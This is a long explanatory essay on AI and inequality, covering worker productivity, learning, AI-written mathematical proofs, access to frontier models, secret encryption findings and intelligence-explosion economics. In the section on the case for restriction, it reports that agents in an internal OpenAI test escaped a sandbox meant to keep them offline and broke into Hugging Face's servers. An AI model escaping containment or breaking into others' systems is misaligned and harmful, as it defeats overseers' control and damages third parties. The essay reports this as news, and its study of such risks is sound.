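| No AI | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| 6 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
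| 8 | 14 | 16 | 2 |

Suppose one of two consultants is the stronger analyst and the other is better with clients. At first AI helps only the weaker analyst, who catches up. Once AI matches the stronger analyst, neither has an advantage in analysis, and the consultant who is better with clients takes the lead. If the stronger analyst were also better with clients, the gap would narrow but the same consultant would stay ahead. The outcome therefore depends on whether people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others, and on how good AI is compared with the people using it.

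The trials with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were sound tests of those models on those tasks, but they are weak evidence about what happens when AI can do most of a job and people differ mainly in how well they choose and check the work.

### Equal workers and unequal incomes

Even if AI made everyone in a job equally productive, incomes could still become more unequal. In a support centre with ten workers, five might solve 6 problems an hour and five might solve 4, for a total of 50. If AI then lets everyone solve 6.25, the gap between workers disappears, but eight people can do the work of ten. If customers bring no more problems than before, the firm can cut two jobs. The savings go to its owners, or to customers if competition forces prices down.

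Experiments that give workers an AI tool cannot show whether employers would then decide they need fewer workers. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that these experiments also give everyone the same task, whereas junior and senior staff usually do different ones. A junior lawyer drafts memos and a partner deals with clients, so AI that writes good memos may replace some junior lawyers instead of making them equal to partners. In earlier work with Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum, Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, compared with firms that did not, while senior employment barely changed. Firms that adopt AI may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that AI caused the fall.

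Inequality between occupations could grow too. If AI doubles what programmers produce and does nothing for cleaners, programmers could become more equal to one another while pulling further ahead of cleaners. Whether their pay also rises faster than cleaners' pay depends on how much more software people want, since a large increase in supply could lower software's price.

AI could also reduce inequality between jobs by making well-paid ones easier to enter. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) estimates that AI will narrow wage inequality whether it improves slowly or quickly, mainly because it simplifies tasks and so lets less skilled workers compete for jobs they could not do before. The cost of adopting AI, which is highest for those workers, weakens the effect but does not remove it. The forecast comes from a model of wages, so it does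 not show how much of the gain would go to the owners of firms and AI systems.

The support workers that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied show how owners might gain at the expense of the most skilled workers. If an assistant learns from the best workers' conversations, the company can pass their skill on to other workers and has less reason to pay extra for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether companies should pay workers for their data. If the best workers stop contributing their own solutions, later versions of the assistant may also be worse at solving new problems.

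## Results that people can use but do not understand

A support worker can solve a customer's problem by sending the reply that an AI assistant suggests, without knowing why the reply works. Long before AI, people relied on knowledge they did not have themselves. The philosopher John Hardwig believed in the theory of relativity, although he had struggled with first-year calculus and could not read the books that set out the evidence. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that such beliefs can still be rational. A patient who knows nothing about hearts can have good reasons to think that a cardiologist does, and would end up with cruder beliefs by insisting on diagnosing themselves.

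Hardwig added the condition that if the patient trusts a family doctor who trusts a cardiologist, somebody in the chain has to have the evidence.

Hardwig's main example was a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists collected the data, five groups in different places analysed it, and many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. He offered two ways to describe this. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence or fully understanding it, or only the group as a whole knows it.

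Both descriptions fit the physicists because they understood the result collectively, with someone able to explain each number. If an AI system writes a proof that nobody has followed, all mathematicians together could not explain it, at least not immediately. Anyone who trusts the proof is ultimately trusting a machine, and the experts are in roughly the same position as Hardwig was with relativity.

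Whether it is dangerous to use a result without understanding it depends on what else people can check. In mathematics, a computer can verify the proof. In most other fields, people have only the AI system's track record. Suppose an AI has recommended the right drug dose in 95 of its last 100 cases. That is a good reason to trust it, but a doctor who does not know how it chose the dose cannot tell whether the next patient is like the five it got wrong.

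### Students who practised with a chatbot

People usually come to understand a subject by working at it, so AI that does the work for them may keep them from learning. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial at a large Turkish high school (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms had four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a tutor version that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI. All then took a test without AI. KQED reports the results in *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*.

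| Practised with | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Test score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127% more | no different |

The first group had learned less from the sessions than classmates who struggled through the problems alone, but they had not forgotten any mathematics. Bastani and colleagues think they learned less because they relied on the chatbot for answers. Students who used AI were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, so they might not have noticed the problem until the test.

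The tutor prevented the harm, which is encouraging, but its users knew no more afterwards than students without AI, even though they had solved more than twice as many practice problems. A school that judged the tutor by practice scores would have badly overrated it. However, the trial covered only four sessions with a 2023 model, and a better tutor used for a year might do more.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

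Adults can also learn less when AI helps them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment in which 52 mostly junior programmers wrote code with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, that half averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant saved about two minutes on the task, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that people who supervise an AI's code need most.

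How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Those who had it write the code, or who kept asking it to fix their mistakes, averaged below 40% on the quiz. Those who asked it about concepts, or had it write code and then questioned it until they understood the result, averaged 65% or more. But only a few people followed each pattern, and they chose it themselves. A programmer who asks about concepts may be more curious, and might have done well anyway. The Turkish trial is firmer evidence that the kind of help matters, because it assigned the tutor to students at random.

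### Knowing that a theorem is true

Experts, too, can now have results they don't understand, and mathematics in 2026 is the clearest case. A proof can show that a statement is true without giving the reader much idea why. For example, the first few odd numbers always add up to a square, as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, or 4 × 4. Algebra proves this in one line, because n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)², but a careful reader could check that line and still not see why the sums are squares. Drawing the numbers as dots shows the reason, since each odd number forms an L-shaped border that turns one square into the next.

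Lean is a program that checks proofs, including long ones. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and Lean accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People still have to make sure that the formal statement of the theorem means what they think it means, but they do not have to follow the argument.

The computer scientist Henry Yuen described what this is like for an expert in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. In 2016 he had proved part of a result about games whose players share quantum entanglement, and proving the rest became one of his favourite open problems. An OpenAI model later solved it. Yuen presumed that the proof was correct, since there was supposed to be a Lean version, but said he would need time to digest it. Until then, he knew that the theorem was true only in Hardwig's vicarious sense, even though he was one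 of the people best placed to explain it.

### The Fields medallists' objection

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Three days later, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, released *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The declaration accepts that AI can solve major problems but objects to AI companies treating such problems as a benchmark, because "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

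Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for advancing mathematical understanding, because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI will supply solutions without this process, and say that ideas from AI would never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians were willing to do this work. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper ran to 166 pages with little of the usual explanation, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, compared such results to being airdropped onto the summit of Everest instead of climbing it.

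Less than a month later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. They covered 372 groups of results, which a single model had produced after trying about 4,000 problems, and the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time (IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). If an expert needed a month to read each manuscript properly, reading them all would take 60 years. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* reported that about 300 results were formalised and that checking everything could take years.

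Some of the papers were also very badly written. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who looked up the solution to a favourite problem and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it.

Errors in the proofs were a smaller problem than the difficulty of understanding them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the three came from a group without Lean proofs. Formal checking can deal with such errors as fast as AI produces proofs, but it does not make the proofs readable. Mathematicians understood no less on 7 October than on 5 October, but the share of known results that anybody understood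 had fallen because the number of known results had jumped.

### How quickly understanding can catch up

Experts can catch up with an AI proof, as Lichtman and Tao did when they shortened the one for the Erdős problem. Researchers have had less time with the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which one has to set n variables to true or false so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. It said that in the worst case the time needed must grow exponentially with n, like 1.1ⁿ or the same expression with some other fixed number above one. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm whose running time the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put at roughly

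exp(n / √log n)

The exponent here grows more slowly than n, which the hypothesis had ruled out. Aaronson (2026) remarked that the news came while researchers were still struggling to digest the earlier results.

On 16 October, an OpenAI model found a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, and Lean checked it the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. OpenAI announced the proof on 26 October. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis in 1999, agreed to lead a group with Ryan Williams to verify and explain the proof (UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*).

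Hundreds of papers assumed the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard. Researchers can drop those conclusions once they know the hypothesis is false, even if they do not understand why. A post of 1 November on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) took this approach, assuming for the sake of discussion that the recent AI proofs were correct. But a researcher who wants to guess which barrier will be overcome next has to know how the algorithm got around this one.

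The Erdős problem and the Exponential Time Hypothesis are probably not typical. Both had specialists who cared about them and had spent years building up the relevant knowledge. The proof of Yuen's problem even began where his own 2016 paper stopped, so he already understood the work it built on. Most of the other manuscripts will have far fewer qualified readers, and some may have none with a month to spare.

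AI could help with this too, since a model that can find a proof might also be able to explain it. Mowshowitz's post includes AI-written explanations, for general readers, of the most important results. They cover what the theorems mean, which is useful but much easier than conveying why the theorems are true. If the Turkish trial's findings apply here, a reader may enjoy a clear explanation and feel well informed, yet still be unable to use the idea without help.

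### Whether understanding was always confined to a few

In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, pointed out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they do not fully understand. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, took decades and runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. On this view, a verified AI proof is one more tool, and mathematicians can choose which results are worth understanding. Nguyen also observed that people use GPS without any expertise, and nobody regrets losing the old methods of determining longitude.

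Nguyen is right that understanding has always been selective. But people wrote the parts of the classification and could explain them, as with Hardwig's physics paper, and GPS has engineers who know how it works and can repair it. The medallists fear a growing body of results for which no such experts exist, and neither example is a case of that. The shortened Erdős proof is a better argument for Nguyen's side, because it shows people becoming experts on a result after it has been proved.

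M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agreed in the same article that mathematics is about understanding, but noted that universities had long rewarded mathematicians for producing papers. He wrote that it would be strange to build institutions around output and then blame machines for being so good at producing it.

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, declined to sign. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he explained that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, including him, want to understand so that they can solve problems. He did not want to tell the second group that their temperament was wrong. If that is so, the second group will lose something to AI even if its results are explained to them.

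Gowers agreed that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by subtracting neighbouring cubes. The differences between 1, 8, 27 and 64 are 7, 19 and 37, the differences between those are 12 and 18, and the difference between those is 6. He found that repeating this process with nth powers always leads to a constant. When teachers later covered the subject, he understood it much better because he had played with it. A child with a chatbot could get the rule in seconds, but would probably miss most of what Gowers gained.

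### Who can do without understanding

People can safely use a result they do not understand when somebody or something else can check it, mistakes do little harm, and they will never have to adapt it. An engineer who needs a verified theorem for one calculation loses almost nothing by skipping the proof. Liam Price, who got the Erdős proof from a single prompt, did not need to understand it because Barreto and Lichtman did. He would have been much worse off with a wrong proof and nobody to ask.

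Learners have more to lose because they give up the ability to check later work, including the AI's. The harm is easy to miss while the tools are available, since assignments look at least as good as before.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said that OpenAI's release had wiped out some early-career researchers' whole research programmes, according to Tom's Hardware. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, expects journals to judge papers by the quality of the mathematics, however much of it AI contributed. Hiring committees have used publications as a sign of ability, but publications are becoming a less reliable sign. Famous professors can rely on their reputations, but doctoral students who understand their subject may now find it hard to show that they do. This is one reason Tao and others want stronger oral examinations, as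 Bumiller reported in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*.

Mathematics also rewards explanation poorly. Prestige goes to whoever solves a problem first, even though everyone benefits from a clear explanation of the solution. The group examining the Exponential Time Hypothesis proof asked how mathematics should credit people who check and explain AI results, and how it should support students (SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*). An advisory panel that OpenAI had approached recommended paying experts to analyse AI results. Without credit or pay for this work, a young mathematician would take a career risk by spending a year on a theorem that a model has already proved.

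People outside a field have the fewest defences against a wrong or biased answer. Hardwig thought that a layperson could seldom judge an expert's reasons, but could ask whether the expert had something to gain and could consult a second expert. He worried less about bias among experts, because their peers would expose it. If no person understands an AI system's answer, no peers can do this. A patient or a small firm can ask another AI system, though it may come from the same company, or ask who profits if they believe the first. They have no equivalent of Lean, the software that mathematicians can use to check proofs.

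## Access to the most capable AI systems

People who doubt one AI system's answer can ask another, but they may not be able to use the most capable one. It may cost too much, its developer or a government may not let them use it, or they may not know that it exists. More money helps only with the first problem. For example, a developer that limits a model to security researchers may turn away other people who could easily pay for it.

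### Turning price into a delay

AI gets cheaper so quickly that high prices mostly just delay access. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI, which looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question.

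This makes it possible to convert a smaller budget into a waiting time. Suppose a large company can just afford the best AI for some job on the day it appears, and a small company has k times less to spend on the same job. The small company has to wait until the price has fallen k-fold. After T years the price has fallen 13^T-fold, so the wait ends when 13^T = k, which gives

T = ln k / ln 13

where ln is the natural logarithm.

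| Small company's budget, compared with the large one's | Wait if prices always fall 13-fold a year | Wait if the fall slows over time |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 3 months | 2 months |
| A tenth | 11 months | 7 months |
| A hundredth | 22 months | 16 months |
| A thousandth | 32 months | 32 months |
| A ten-thousandth | 43 months | 50 months |

The last column uses Roodman and Bye's finding that the cost of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold two years later. The column assumes that the rate declines steadily on a log scale for two years and then stays at 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competitors match it. If so, someone with a tenth of the leader's budget catches up sooner than the simple formula implies, while someone with a ten-thousandth catches up later.

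Under the simple formula, a small company with a hundredth of the budget waits about 1.8 years. At METR's latest doubling time, that delay leaves it more than 60-fold behind.

The formula assumes that the small company always switches to the cheapest model that can do the job. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, Epoch's researchers concede that real users do not always switch. A firm that reviews its software once a year could wait up to a year longer. The researchers also warn that developers may train models specifically for the tests, so a cheap new model might match an expensive old one on the tests but do worse at real work.

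The formula also assumes that the trend will continue, but Epoch has only three years of data, and estimates of its pace differ. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold a year on another. Someone with a hundredth of the leader's budget would wait about 1.4 years at the faster rate and about 4 years at the slower one.

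Prices could rise if developers stopped subsidising heavy users. In *The end of free tokens*, Osinga (2026) reports paying $200 for a month of Claude usage that would have cost about $5,099 at list prices. Osinga acknowledges that list prices may be well above Anthropic's real costs, but still thinks the gap is too large to last.

### Why heavy use is still expensive

The 13-fold fall applies to a fixed level of performance, and many users keep moving to a higher one. Agents also use far more tokens than chatbots because they call a model many times per job, as *The AI Trap We're Walking Into* explains. If the price per token falls tenfold but an agent uses 50 times as many tokens as a chatbot, the bill is five times as high. Developers also have to recover the cost of training a frontier model, which has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper,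 but human thought remains priceless*.

Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in the first four months of the year and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month, according to Fortune (2026). Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that among businesses using the corporate spending platform Ramp, the 1% that use AI most heavily spend about $7,200 per employee per month. That is 360 times the price of ChatGPT Plus. If budgets were the only difference, the formula would put a Plus subscriber about 2.3 years behind an employee at one of these firms. This is probably an overestimate, because a subscription can buy much more than its price suggests, as Osinga's did.

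These firms' spending per employee fell by nearly 10% in August, and frontier models' share of usage on Ramp's platform fell from about 53% to 45% in roughly a month. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, said companies were steering employees towards mid-tier models, which were cheaper and "also really good". Many office jobs, then, do not need the best model, so people who cannot afford it lose little on them.

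Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that the length of tasks AI could complete doubled about every three months even among models that stayed within a strict cost limit, which suggests that higher spending is not the main reason AI is improving. It warned that AI may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make its work look less expensive than it is.

### The token divide

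Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* (2026) that falling prices alone will not close a growing gap in access to intelligence itself. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, similarly fears a country in which justice, opportunity and self-government go to whoever has the largest AI budget.

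Frazier, who teaches law at the University of Texas, imagines Maria, the owner of a taqueria in Laredo. Her landlord's lawyer uses AI to draft an eviction notice, her insurer to deny a claim, and a competitor to undercut her prices. Maria has a free chatbot that stops after five exchanges.

Falling prices would solve part of Maria's problem quickly. At Epoch's rate, AI help that costs $100 a month now would cost about $8 in a year and 60 cents in two. That help could be enough for her to learn what the eviction notice means and which deadlines apply. But the landlord's lawyer will have better AI by then, so she could still lose if the result depends on who makes the stronger argument. She also has to answer the notice now. The token divide is therefore most serious when people compete or cannot wait, and much less serious for someone who wants help with a household budget.

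Small customers may also have trouble getting enough affordable computing power. Frazier points out that the largest companies get priority for extra tokens. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, but demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

Frazier wants Congress to give every American a monthly allowance of tokens to spend with any approved provider. A charge on large developers or money that now supports broadband could pay for it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested giving everyone a share of a future OpenAI model's computing power, but Frazier prefers the allowance because it would not make everyone depend on one company. An allowance set in dollars would buy more AI of a given quality each year. But Peru's laptop programme is a reason to doubt that an allowance would do much for people who do not know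 what to use it for.

Small software companies can be at a disadvantage when they compete with the developer whose model they build on. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) proposes barring developers from unfairly disadvantaging such rivals on price, speed or quality. Price can also limit scrutiny of developers. At an event covered in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), Frazier said that only people with tokens and chips could do the research needed to hold AI companies accountable.

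### Cheap and open models

Basic use of AI is already close to free in some places. OpenAI funds a free version of ChatGPT partly through advertising, according to its *AI for self empowerment* (2026). Xiong's *Intelligence at Marginal Cost* reports that China's state-owned telecom companies sell tokens much as they sell mobile data, with 10 million a month costing as little as 9.9 yuan, or about $1.40. That is plenty for someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day. But American businesses were paying 68 cents per million tokens by September, and at that price $7,200 buys more than 10 billion tokens, a thousand times as many as the Chinese plan provides in a month.

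Open-weight models could narrow the gap further. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. *The AI Trap We're Walking Into* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the best open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones on key benchmarks. The largest open models need expensive servers, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the frontier.

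Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform use open-source or Chinese models. Some businesses may doubt that benchmark scores reflect real work, or may not want to run their own servers. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) adds that closed models are also getting cheaper at any given level of capability, so open models may threaten their developers less than it appears. OpenAI's finance chief said that Luna, after an 80% price cut, cost less than some Chinese open-weight models.

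For someone on a small budget, it hardly matters which kind of model wins this competition, as long as it continues. But open models have the separate advantage that nobody can take back a copy a user has already downloaded.

### Who has permission

In 2026, developers and the US government restricted access to several of the most capable models. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to a small number of trusted organisations, and OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol as a preview to chosen partners, according to Axios. In September, OpenAI said its next model, Astra, had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. It planned a broad release but would at first give Astra's strongest cyber abilities only to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

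Some of these restrictions are narrow. Anthropic's November announcement describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, with strong safeguards on Fable for cybersecurity and biology. Lack of access to Mythos therefore matters little to a novelist who uses Fable but may matter a great deal to a security researcher.

In June the Commerce Department imposed the year's broadest restriction, using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Fable was offline worldwide for nearly three weeks. Customers who relied on it for their work had to switch to another model or wait, no matter how much they were willing to pay.

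An executive order that month also called for developers to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order calls this voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice. At the latest doubling time, a 30-day lead means time horizons only about 20% longer. Early access probably helps officials more with comprehension, since they can learn what a model does before the public has to deal with it.

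### The case for restriction and its cost

The main argument for restricting a model is that attackers and defenders can use the same abilities. An AI system that can find flaws in a hospital's software helps whichever side uses it first. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the signatories also thought defenders could use this period to fix weaknesses that had built up over years.

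Broadband Breakfast reports that in July, during an internal OpenAI test, agents escaped from an environment that should have kept them off the internet. They broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents ran on Sol and a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

A head start helps defenders only until others get similar abilities. If open-weight models are four months behind, restricting a model gives defenders roughly four months, after which its developer no longer decides who has those abilities. That may be long enough to fix the most widely used software, but many organisations take longer to install a fix.

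Limiting early access mostly disadvantages people whom developers have no particular reason to trust. A large bank with a security team is an obvious candidate for access. A clinic with an obscure booking system faces some of the same attackers, but has to hope that someone with access will examine that system. Early previews of general-purpose models are harder to justify than early access for security work, because they also give the chosen partners an advantage in ordinary work. Previews let a developer find faults while few people are using the model. That is a reason for keeping them short and small, but not for reserving them for favoured companies.

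### Models that only their developers use

Developers can use a model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. This is called internal deployment. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that companies would use their most advanced systems internally first, and that almost no rules governed this.

Developers have ordinary reasons for deploying a model internally. They need to test it, and the best version may be too expensive to offer to millions of people. But internal deployment creates a different kind of inequality than a high price or a restricted release does. A company that cannot get Mythos at least knows it exists, and can read about what it does and prepare for competitors who have it. If a developer says nothing about a model, even well-informed outsiders will underestimate what AI can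 do.

The usual delay between internal use and release is hard to measure because developers seldom publish the date their staff started using a model. Outsiders only occasionally learn about unreleased models. The Hugging Face break-in revealed something about one such model's abilities, and METR and Redwood Research then wrote a long account of it, but this evidence came from an accident. At the latest doubling time, even a three-month delay would put staff nearly twofold ahead, and they could use the model to help build the next one.

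### Flaws in encryption

Developers can also announce a discovery while keeping its content secret. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics but named no algorithm. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

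Anthropic had handled earlier discoveries differently, publishing attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

The argument for withholding the newer findings is strong. Attackers could use a published method at once, while organisations may need years to replace their encryption. Defenders also do not need to understand the flaws to protect themselves, because they can switch to the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. The companies say that these standards rest on different mathematics and are unaffected. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish their switch in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

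Outsiders have to take a lot on trust about the encryption flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI say their models found. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on 2 December three federal agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate notice from one of them, the National Security Agency, described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The two descriptions may be compatible, but independent cryptographers cannot examine the flaws to judge for themselves, or check whether the new standards avoid them.

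The secrecy also affects markets. Bitcoin owners authorise payments with signatures based on elliptic curves. The companies did not say whether that mathematics was affected, so people who had seen the findings had important information that other traders lacked. Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the statement and then fell back.

The companies may not be able to keep the flaws secret for long. If OpenAI and Anthropic found the same weaknesses independently, other laboratories could probably find them too. Even if they found different ones, two companies making such discoveries within months suggests that more will follow. The companies acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States also do research, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

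In the meantime, a small business can follow the official advice to replace all its old encryption. But because it does not know which algorithm is weak, it cannot tell whether to start with its website, payments or backups.

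## Who would lead in an intelligence explosion

A company that keeps its best AI system to itself can use that system to build the next one. The statistician I. J. Good described where this might lead in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

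Good's argument leaves out how hard each improvement is. If every step takes ten times as much thought as the last and makes the machine only twice as clever, progress soon becomes very slow. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning the gains in intelligence that a system gets by using its existing intelligence to develop better algorithms or faster computers.

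An intelligence explosion would not make people less equal if everyone got the results at once. The argument that it would open very large gaps needs four premises:

1. AI that does AI research speeds up AI progress.
2. The most capable systems exist first inside a few developers.
3. Everyone else fails to catch up in proportion.
4. A lead in AI becomes a lead in wealth or power.

Each premise can be partly true, and the size of the gap depends on how far each one holds.

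### Whether AI research can feed on itself

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked what would happen if AI did all AI research while the stock of computer chips stayed the same, so that only software could improve. The answer depends on r, the number of times software capability doubles when the total research ever done doubles.

Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each doubling of capability takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But each doubling also gives the AI researchers twice as much capacity for work. The time a doubling takes therefore changes at each step by a factor of

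2^(1/r) / 2

If r is greater than one, this is less than one, so progress keeps accelerating. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | about 4½ years |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 4.4 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 2.7 months |

In reality r would have to fall eventually, because there is a limit to what any software can do with a fixed set of chips. Nobody knows how far above human ability that limit is.

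Eth and Davidson took most of their estimates of r from Epoch AI, which had compared gains in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. The central estimate was 1.4 for image recognition, the field most like today's AI, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It was 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Efficiency figures miss many of the ways AI improves, so Eth and Davidson raised their guess to between 1 and 4. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips to experiment on. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming hardware stays fixed and people don't decide to prevent it.

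A large gap does not require r to exceed one. In one example, r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. Progress slows from the start, but the first year still brings about five years' worth at the 2025 pace, the second about one and a half, and the third about one. A burst of that size could matter a great deal to whoever had it first.

### Chips, training runs and people

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a thousand extra researchers may achieve little if they all have to queue for the same machines. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how far research labour can replace computing power. In their main model, the two were strong substitutes, so abundant AI labour could keep progress going. In an alternative model that accounts for the growing size of experiments on frontier models, they were strong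 complements, so extra labour alone would do very little. The data were limited, and the two results differ so much that they leave the question open.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computation that experiments need. Researchers can often learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems that used less than a thousandth of its training computation. AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it once the result is clear. These replies are reasonable, but they are weaker if the most useful ideas show their value only at full scale.

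Training takes time as well as chips. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they would fit into eight months. Developers would have to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs, so Eth and Davidson expect that training time is more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent it.

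People could also be the bottleneck until AI can do every part of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes getting more AI research out of each chip from reducing the share of tasks that only humans can do. The distinction matters because research tasks depend on one another. Even if AI did nine-tenths of a project instantly, the project would go only ten times faster if people still needed as long as before for the remaining tenth.

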